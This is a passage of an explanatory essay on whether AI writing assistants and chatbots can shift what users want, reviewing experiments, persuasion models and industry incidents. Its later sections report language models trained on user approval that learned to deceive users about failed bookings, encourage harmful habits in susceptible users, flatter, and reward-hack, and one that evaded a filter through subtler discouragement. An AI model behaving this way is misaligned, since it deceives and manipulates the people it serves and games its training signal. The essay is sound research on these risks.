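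Glickman and Sharot measured this sort of accumulation directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). People saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but a first set of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an AI system on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

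Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they had taken on its bias rather than copied its answer.

When participants saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow. When they saw the AI's answers but believed a person had given them, their bias grew less, to 55.3%. The AI was more influential partly because its answers were more consistently biased and partly because people knew it was an AI. Both reasons apply to the resident's assistant if it leans the same way in every letter.

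People also misjudged how much the bias had affected them. In another task, they estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, with help from either an accurate algorithm or one that overestimated by about 25 points. The two algorithms influenced them equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A user's feeling that her assistant's slant hasn't affected her is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

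These tasks are very different from wanting something. Questions about faces and dots have correct answers, and Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from a system one believes is better at the task, but whether to give up parking for a cycle lane has no correct answer in that sense. Another of their experiments, somewhat closer to everyday opinion, asked 100 people to pick from six faces the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some of them then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they chose white men more often, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not. Even so, this is a belief about who holds a job, and someone can hold it without wanting the job to go to a white man. The results also concern how bias builds up, and don't show how much of it people would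 keep after weeks away from the AI.

### Following people's choices for weeks

To settle whether drafts cause lasting changes in what people want, researchers would have to find out what people want before they see any drafts, randomly assign the drafts, and observe real choices weeks later.

Researchers could begin by asking residents of several towns to divide £20 between a cycling group and a group that campaigns for residents' parking, and then pay out the money for some of those decisions, chosen at random. This measures a want better than a rating does, because money given to one group can't go to the other. Some residents should skip this step, so that researchers can check whether being asked affects later choices.

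A month later, everyone would write to the council about a proposed lane. The researchers would randomly give people three supporting drafts, three opposing drafts, a balanced set or no drafts at all. The supporting and opposing drafts should be equally well written, so that the effect of good prose isn't mistaken for the effect of a slant. Straight afterwards, the researchers would survey half of each group to check that the familiar short-term shift had occurred. The other half should skip the survey, so that they couldn't later be repeating an answer they gave in it.

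Six weeks after that, a different organisation would offer everyone another £20 to divide, without mentioning the letters. *Does choice change preferences?*, a preregistered experiment, is a useful model for this part. It randomised which options people had "merely" chosen and tested whether they picked those options more often in later decisions. It was designed to avoid deception and hypothetical choices, two weaknesses of the earlier research.

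The experiment would have to be large. In the 2023 co-writing experiment, the favourable and critical assistants moved attitudes about 0.41 standard deviations apart. If half of that difference remained after six weeks, researchers would need about 370 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. Comparing one slanted group with people who had no drafts would take about 1,300 in each group, because the expected difference is about half as big. An effect on choices would be even harder to detect. Suppose each person had to give the whole £20 to one group, and supporting drafts raised the share choosing the cycling group from 50% to 55%. Detecting that would take about 1,560 people in each experimental group who were still taking part at the end. Sharot and colleagues lost more than half of their participants, though over three years. Dropouts could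 also bias the result if people who disliked their drafts were more likely to leave.

If the groups' attitudes still differed after six weeks but they divided the money in the same way, the sceptic could reasonably say that the drafts had changed what people think of cycle lanes without changing what they want. The sceptic could no longer say this if people who saw supporting drafts gave more to the cycling group. Finding no difference between the groups on either measure would support the sceptic only if the experiment was large enough to rule out a shift worth worrying about.

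Researchers would still learn little about regular use from a single letter, so some participants should write with the same slanted assistant every week for two months and then stop. If their choices diverged while they were using it and converged again afterwards, the drafts would have changed their wants only temporarily. But if people never stop using an assistant, a temporary change could have the same practical effect as a lasting one.

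## Whether choosing which drafts to show is enough

A proposer that shows only one side of a question might steer people even if every draft is honest. A defender would say that someone who can reject every draft controls the outcome. Researchers studied a similar arrangement in politics long before AI assistants existed.

### Control over the outcome when wants stay fixed

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models referendums in which an official called the agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter doesn't control, such as zero or last year's amount. The model assumes that the setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what voters want.

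The same reasoning applies to one user and one draft. Suppose every possible letter about the cycle lane has a position on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour). The resident has now settled on mild opposition, so her ideal letter is at 40. If she rejects the draft, she will have no time to write her own and will sign a neighbour's angry petition, which is at 20. She judges letters only by their distance from 40 and accepts any draft that is no worse than the petition, which means any draft from 20 to 60. The proposer's target is 100, so it shows her a letter at 60.

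She sends a letter that mildly supports the lane when she wanted to mildly oppose it, although nobody has lied to her or changed her mind. Her right to reject the draft protects her only from letters she likes less than the petition. Adding drafts at 70 and 80 wouldn't help her, because she would still pick the one at 60.

The proposer's power depends on her fallback. If her fallback f is below 40, she accepts drafts up to 40 + (40 − f) = 80 − f.

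| Her fallback | Most supportive draft she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 35 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 |

Romer and Rosenthal prove that a worse fallback never hurts the setter in this situation. Their proof needs only single-peaked preferences, meaning that a voter's satisfaction rises until spending reaches her ideal and falls after that. Suppose she prefers a proposal E to a lower fallback f, and someone replaces f with an even lower fallback g. Because f lies between g and E, it can't be worse than both. It is worse than E, so it must be at least as good as g, so she also prefers E to g.

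Voters can be better off when an official may raise some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no school budget at all. An AI system that proposes drafts likewise has the most power over people who would struggle to write without it, such as someone writing in a second language or someone who has relied on an assistant for years.

Unlike the voters in the model, the resident can edit a draft or ask for another. Suppose rewriting a draft to match her ideal is as unpleasant for her as sending a letter 5 points away from it. She would then edit any draft above 45, and the proposer would lose most of its power. In practice, people may not edit much, since writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually left the AI's paragraph unedited.

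Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For example, it covers a single vote, though Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, went on to consider a sequence of elections. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the setter wants and know less about the proposal than about the status quo, but can rely on credible endorsements. Users of a drafting assistant are probably in a similar position, except that they rarely have such endorsements.

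### When accepted drafts move the ideal

So far, the resident's ideal has stayed at 40. The following illustration, with invented numbers, lets it change. Suppose she accepts any draft within 20 points of her current ideal, and each accepted draft moves that ideal a tenth of the way towards it. If wₜ is her ideal before round t and dₜ is the position of the draft she accepts, then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + 0.1(dₜ − wₜ)

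One proposer always shows the user a draft 20 points above her current ideal. Another alternates between drafts 20 points above and 20 points below it.

| Round | One-sided proposer: draft | Her ideal afterwards | Alternating proposer: draft | Her ideal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 42 |
| 2 | 62 | 44 | 22 | 40 |
| 3 | 64 | 46 | 60 | 42 |
| 4 | 66 | 48 | 22 | 40 |
| 10 | 78 | 60 | 22 | 40 |

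The one-sided proposer moves her ideal from 40 to 60 in ten rounds, while the alternating proposer returns it to 40 after every pair of drafts. She accepts all ten drafts from each, and every draft is 20 points from her ideal at the time. An approval signal that recorded only acceptances would therefore be the same for both. But in the tenth round she accepts a draft at 78 from the one-sided proposer, which she would have rejected in the first round. Optimising a system's reward would favour the one-sided policy only if shifting users increased that reward.

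This result depends on each accepted draft moving her ideal and on that movement lasting. Selection then determines only the direction. If drafts didn't move her ideal, it would stay at 40 with either proposer. If they did, but only 60% of any shift survived until the next round, as roughly happened over a week in the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, the total shift would level off at 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 points, and her ideal would never pass 45.

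The range of drafts she accepts also has to move with her ideal. If she kept comparing drafts with her original view and rejected anything above 60, her ideal would reach only about 53 after ten rounds and would never pass 60. Remembering what she used to think would therefore partly protect her. But in this illustration rejected drafts have no effect, whereas Bhat and colleagues found that suggested topics reappeared in text people wrote themselves.

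### A user who knows how the drafts were chosen

The resident in the illustration never asks why she is seeing these particular drafts. If she knew that the proposer always showed letters 20 points above her ideal, whatever the merits of the lane, she could learn nothing about those merits from the letters' positions. She might still learn from an argument in one of them, but she would have no reason to change her ideal just because the letters supported the lane.

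In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how far someone can persuade a rational person who knows exactly how the information was chosen. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both believe at first that the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate and must report the result honestly.

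Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with one that gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. The probability of an incriminating result is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the defendants with that result are guilty. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

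The prosecutor can't move her beliefs upwards on average, however. After an incriminating result she thinks guilt 50% likely, and after the other result she is certain of innocence. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, exactly where it started. In general, if μ₀ is the starting belief and τ(μ) is the probability of ending with belief μ, then

Σ μ τ(μ) = μ₀, summed over every belief μ she could end with

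Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction that rationality places on the beliefs an investigation can produce. It rules out anything like the steady climb from 40 to 60, because a rational person who could foresee that her belief would rise would raise it immediately. But a proposer could still gain if it only needed her belief to reach a threshold. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the lane would make the street safer, and will sign a supporting letter once she thinks the chance is at least 50%. With the prosecutor's method, the proposer could get her signature 60% of the time.

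The average also depends on whose probabilities are used. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes that both sides start with the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) shows that, under some conditions, a persuader can gain for almost every pair of starting beliefs, even if they would gain nothing when both sides agreed. For example, if the proposer had good evidence that the chance of a safer street was 60%, it would expect the whole truth to raise the resident's belief from 30% to 60% on average, and few people would object to that kind of influence.

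A more practical difficulty is that the judge knows the prosecutor's method. Kamenica (2019) explains that in the usual version of the model, the sender can commit to a rule in advance. The outcomes are the same if the sender instead publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. A drafting assistant usually makes no such public choice, so its users have to guess how it selected their drafts.

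The restriction applies only to beliefs about facts, and what someone wants may not be a fact. If the resident is still discovering a preference she already has, she is uncertain about a fact, and if she is rational, her estimate of it should not drift in a predictable direction. But if her preference is constructed, there may be no fact for her to estimate, and the mathematics doesn't rule out a steady drift.

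### Ignoring what was withheld

Even people who know a selection rule often fail to allow for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, had participants at the University of Bonn estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

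In one round, the first number was 150. People who guessed "above" then saw 110, 130 and 70, while 70 and 90 stayed hidden. The four visible numbers average 115. But anyone who knew the rule could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100, and so would average about 70. Counting each as 70 brings the estimate down to 100.

A control group saw the same numbers plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one, which gave them the same information without requiring any inference. Their median answer in this round was 100, compared with 110 for people who had to allow for the hidden numbers themselves. Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the hidden numbers and 1 means averaging only the visible ones. Across all eight rounds, selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. Many people made either the full correction or none.

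Many participants apparently did not think of the hidden numbers, although all had shown that they understood the rule. To test whether the correction was too hard, Enke hid numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for. Many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half.

Enke's reminder worked better than the warnings about bias that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested, which made no difference. This may be because Enke's participants could work out roughly what was missing, while a writer who knows that her suggestions are slanted still doesn't know what the withheld ones would have said. Enke's task also had a correct answer, an average, and people may reason differently about a matter of opinion such as a cycle lane.

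*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver. If receivers assumed the worst when a sender said nothing, every sender with better news would gain by disclosing it. In the experiment, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect, in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

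Feedback may not always help. In one version of Enke's experiment, participants learned the right answer after each early round but still neglected the hidden numbers just as much in later rounds. A user of a drafting assistant gets less feedback than they did, because she never finds out which drafts it withheld.

### Changing the order of search results

Search engines influence what people read by ranking pages as well as by leaving some out. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments on ranking with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said how they would vote before and after using a mock search engine to read about candidates. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, others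 saw pages favouring a rival first, and a control group saw a mixture.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This figure is the relative increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate, so a 20% shift in an evenly divided group would raise the candidate's support from 50% to 60%. The researchers could also disguise the bias, for example by placing a page that favoured the other candidate near the top, so that people showed no awareness of it.

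These experiments are evidence that selection can be enough, since the researchers changed only the order of the pages. But the American participants were choosing between candidates in an Australian election, and most of them probably knew very little about those candidates. The experiment was also their only source of information, whereas real voters have friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. The Indian participants were voters in an election that was under way, and the effect on them was smaller. All the participants reported their voting intentions straight after searching, so the experiments don't show how long the shift would have lasted. The search results may also have changed only what participants believed about the candidates, and not what they wanted from a government.

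### Choosing statements by predicted endorsement

The Habermas Machine, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, is closer to a drafting assistant because it writes many candidate texts and chooses among them by predicted approval. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with British adults, usually in groups of five.

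Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the winner. The researchers repeated this process to produce several winners, which the members rated and ranked. Members then criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system used their criticisms to produce revised versions in the same way. The members knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They also rated their own positions on the questions before and after the session.

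Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time over statements by human mediators, whom the researchers had trained and offered bonuses. The mediators were not professionals, but the comparison shows that the task was hard for people too.

Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side of the question, so a group split four to one scored 60. In three sets of groups, this score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The researchers had trained the machine to win endorsement, not to change anyone's opinion.

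To check whether people were just responding to each other's views, the researchers had another 372 participants read and rate each other's opinions without seeing any group statements. Agreement in those groups did not change. But on questions where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, opinions converged by a similar amount. The convergence may come from reading a good compromise, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

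Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of discussions and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. Some of them may have found better words for an opinion they already held, as with the paragraphs in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

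### Checks for bias in the machine

A system that selects for endorsement could push everyone towards the majority, because statements that please the majority win more support. Tessler and colleagues estimated each text's position by converting the text into a list of numbers and measuring where it fell between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. Opinions still moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

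The researchers then tested whether groups that saw more statements on the majority's side moved further towards the majority, and found no clear relationship. They concluded that groups moved because of what the statements said, not how often people saw the majority's position. If so, the arguments in the statements might matter more than a slant that an auditor could detect by counting statements on each side.

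The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who were demographically representative of the United Kingdom. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, so the researchers could compare how the groups moved. The groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
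| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and opinions on Brexit did not change. Opinions might have shifted in the same direction across groups because the same good arguments came up in each group, or because the machine was biased the same way every time. A simple left-wing or right-wing bias would not easily explain greater support for both asylum seekers and national pride, though the machine could be biased in different directions on different topics.

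Tessler and colleagues tested for such a slant by comparing groups. Those that saw more statements on the "agree" side were not clearly more likely to move towards agreement. The estimated slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no relationship and with one about twice as strong as the estimate. The position scores were also imprecise, explaining only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings. The comparison makes a large slant that differed between groups less likely, but it could not have revealed one that was the same in every group.

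Later commentary has mostly raised different concerns. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people who write privately to a machine miss the chance to build relationships with each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

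The experiments also don't separate the effect of selecting statements from the effect of writing them. To do that, researchers could show some groups the predicted winner and others a statement drawn at random from the same 16, then compare how far opinions moved. Some of the random statements would be worse written, so a third set of groups should see statements that raters had judged as clear as the winners but that had lower predicted support. If the predicted winners moved opinions further than these did, selecting statements for approval would have changed people's opinions, even though the same model wrote every statement.

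## Whether systems trained today learn to steer

A company can use users' approval to shape an assistant in several ways, and only some of them reward changing what users want. With immediate selection, the model writes or picks the draft the user is most likely to approve now. With multi-turn training, the company trains the model on all the approval a user gives over many exchanges. With version selection, the company gives different groups of users different versions of the assistant and keeps the version that scores best on approval.

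In the earlier example of the user who wants distinctive letters, his approval stays at 60% if the assistant leaves his taste alone. If it proposes bland letters instead, his approval falls to 30% for two rounds and then rises to 95%.

| What the company rewards | Leaving him alone | Shifting him |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the next draft | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Total approval over ten rounds | 6.00 | 8.20 |
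| Approval in the tenth round, compared across versions | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Immediate selection gives the bland letters no advantage, although it could still change his taste as a side effect. Multi-turn training favours them if it is good enough to find them. Version selection can favour them even if the company trained every version only on immediate approval. If one version happens to write blandly and each user stays with one version, its users will be the most satisfied by the tenth round. The company will then keep that version without knowing why its users are satisfied.

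### How comparing versions can reward a change in users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this effect in simple programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied algorithms that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that alters its readers' interests or drives some readers away. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the system learns as though it wouldn't.

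One of their tests was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Score for defecting now | Score for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to a program's score in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by one point, so a program averages 0 if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Cooperating resembles showing the bland letter, which earns less approval today and more later. The researchers trained the programs to maximise only the current round's score, so the programs should have learned to defect. With ordinary training, they almost always did.

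The researchers then added an outer loop that selected among learners. Several copies of the program learned in parallel, and the outer loop regularly replaced the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. It also made random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from its current score, but in large populations the copies often ended up cooperating. A copy that was cooperating had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its latest score tended to be high and the outer loop tended to preserve it.

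The same thing sometimes happened without an outer loop. Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It credited the current move with points that came from the previous one. A reward that covers a single step, like the simplified one Cursor describes for its code suggestions, therefore does not guarantee that a system will ignore the later effects of its actions.

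Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a user arrived, and the recommender predicted which topic the user would click on and put an article on that topic at the top. Seeing a topic at the top always made that type of user more interested in it. Users who disliked the top article became less likely to come back. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with the outer loop and 20 times without it.

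With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left. Better predictions alone might have caused more change, so the researchers compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those trained with the outer loop changed users more when accuracy was above 60% but less when it was below, perhaps because only strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

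The researchers built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so the results show that selecting the best performers can increase existing drift, but not that real readers would change. Part of the gain may also have come from losing people who were hard to predict, since the pattern depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests. A drafting assistant's average approval could rise in a similar way if the resident stopped using it because it wrote clumsy letters against the cycle lane, even though nobody's wants had changed.

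### Training language models on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test with language models. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers used the best and worst ratings as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings, with about 128,000 different conversation openings.

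| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful habit that the user wanted to indulge | Encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
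| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in a similar way.

Most of these results are about pleasing people who already want something. The booking setting comes closer to steering. When the booking failed, the trained model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to mind the failed booking, so the model could gain approval by weakening a desire it couldn't satisfy. But the user was another language model, and the researchers measured what the assistant wrote, not whether a person would have stopped wanting to go.

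The advice setting resembles the resident's position because the simulated users began undecided. After training, the model greatly increased the share who took the risk. The researchers had made the risk turn out well, which led users to give higher ratings later. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The result shows that training can teach a model to change someone's choice when the new choice leads to higher ratings.

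Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so in another version of that setting the researchers made only some users susceptible and gave the model background information about each person. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result still held when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

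An average over all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few. If a drafting assistant moved 2% of users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and left the rest unchanged, the average would move by 0.4 points, far too little for the co-writing experiments to detect.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have been falsely reassured.

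The other safeguard used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned a subtler form of influence, discouraging users from booking.

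These experiments provide little evidence about multi-turn training because the conversations were only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve. Their expectation is consistent with the formal argument that longer horizons increase the reward for influencing users, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

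The researchers also had some models write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the user's situation made that hard to defend. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its reply, so it is weak evidence about whether the model was pursuing influence as a goal.

### Training on real people's reactions

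Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment on a chat assistant that people were already using. The developers rewarded the model partly for replies that were likely to receive a "Love" reaction. Compared with the original model, Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight on this signal and by 28% with a heavy one. They rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

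The heavily weighted model also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers call this reward hacking, or raising the score in a way the designers didn't intend. They found that the signal mainly affected the model's personality. The extra reactions could have come from people who already liked a warmer manner, so they are not evidence that anyone's taste changed.

Cursor also trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' real reactions. The company found that Composer had learned to sometimes ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This exploited a gap in the scoring and didn't require changing what programmers wanted. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The company says that most interactions with Composer are still short, and names learning from longer ones as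 a next step.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. It sets out conditions under which those judgements bias the reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour. A model that shifts towards agreement has adapted to its users' opinions, which is almost the opposite of changing them.

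### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI used user feedback twice in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, first as an extra reward signal in training and then in a trial before launch. The trial looked at users' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. A tendency that pleased people could therefore benefit from their immediate approval during training and again when OpenAI chose which version to launch.

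OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to ratings. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. It also had no pre-launch test that specifically tracked sycophancy, so it had little besides a few testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable user data.

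The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. According to that account, a version labelled "HH" was the favourite in tests because users returned to it more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Return rates are a clearer case of version selection than thumbs-up ratings, because they depend on what happens after the conversation. However, they don't show whether someone returned because the assistant was useful, because it was flattering, or because they had begun to depend on it.

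OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it could worsen the problem of systems changing what users want. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Alice is satisfied in the long run because her assistant has soothed her out of wanting to eat better. A measure of long-term satisfaction would count that as a success unless it also accounted for what she originally wanted.

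The episode shows that a major company's training and testing can favour a model that pleases people too much. It is weak evidence about whether such a model changes what users want, because the update was in use for no more than about five days, which left little time for gradual change, and OpenAI reports only how users responded to the model.

### Handing judgement to an assistant

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, so their subject only partly overlaps with preference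 shifts.

Someone's authentic values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these problems. For value judgements, a conversation had this potential if the user relied on Claude to decide what was right or wrong. For example, a user might repeatedly ask whether her partner was behaving badly and accept Claude's answers without considering what she thought.

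One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, since a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human answered "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the following approximate figures.

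| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The figures for value judgements count conversations in which people handed over a judgement, whether or not their values changed. They could include a conversation in which someone asks Claude whether she was right to miss a wedding and hears what she already believed. The researchers also looked for signs that a value judgement had been distorted, such as later regret, and found none in the main sample. But they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, and a person whose wants had changed would probably see nothing to regret.

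In the figures for actions, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote ready-to-send text for a personal decision. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying, and users apparently sent the messages with little or no change.

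The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They describe one group of about 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

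These are the clearest real examples of drafts leading people to do something they didn't want to do. They are also evidence against a preference shift in those cases, because people regretted the messages by the standards they held before. If the drafts had also changed those standards, the same messages might have caused no regret and left no sign in the transcript.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether they concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

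This pattern suggests that approval falls when people notice that something has gone wrong and stays high when they don't. Training a system on those ratings would therefore give it little signal about influence that its users never recognised. But people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The researchers also couldn't know how the same people would have rated a reply that returned the decision to them.

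Another experiment in the study tested immediate selection. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a reply that did so and generated 32 replies to each. They then chose among the replies using a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer, much as a proposer might choose from fifty letters. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share that took over the user's judgement. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so a model trained only on users' ratings might have given a different result.

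The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, sharply around June 2025. The rise could come from an assistant gradually making people more willing to defer, from people becoming more comfortable discussing personal problems, or from a change in who leaves ratings. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

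Anthropic thinks people mostly gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude went along with it. That fits the transcripts, in which users typically asked for verdicts and scripts. The researchers couldn't tell whether earlier conversations had strengthened users' wish to defer, because they analysed each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next.

### Testing for wants that are easier to satisfy

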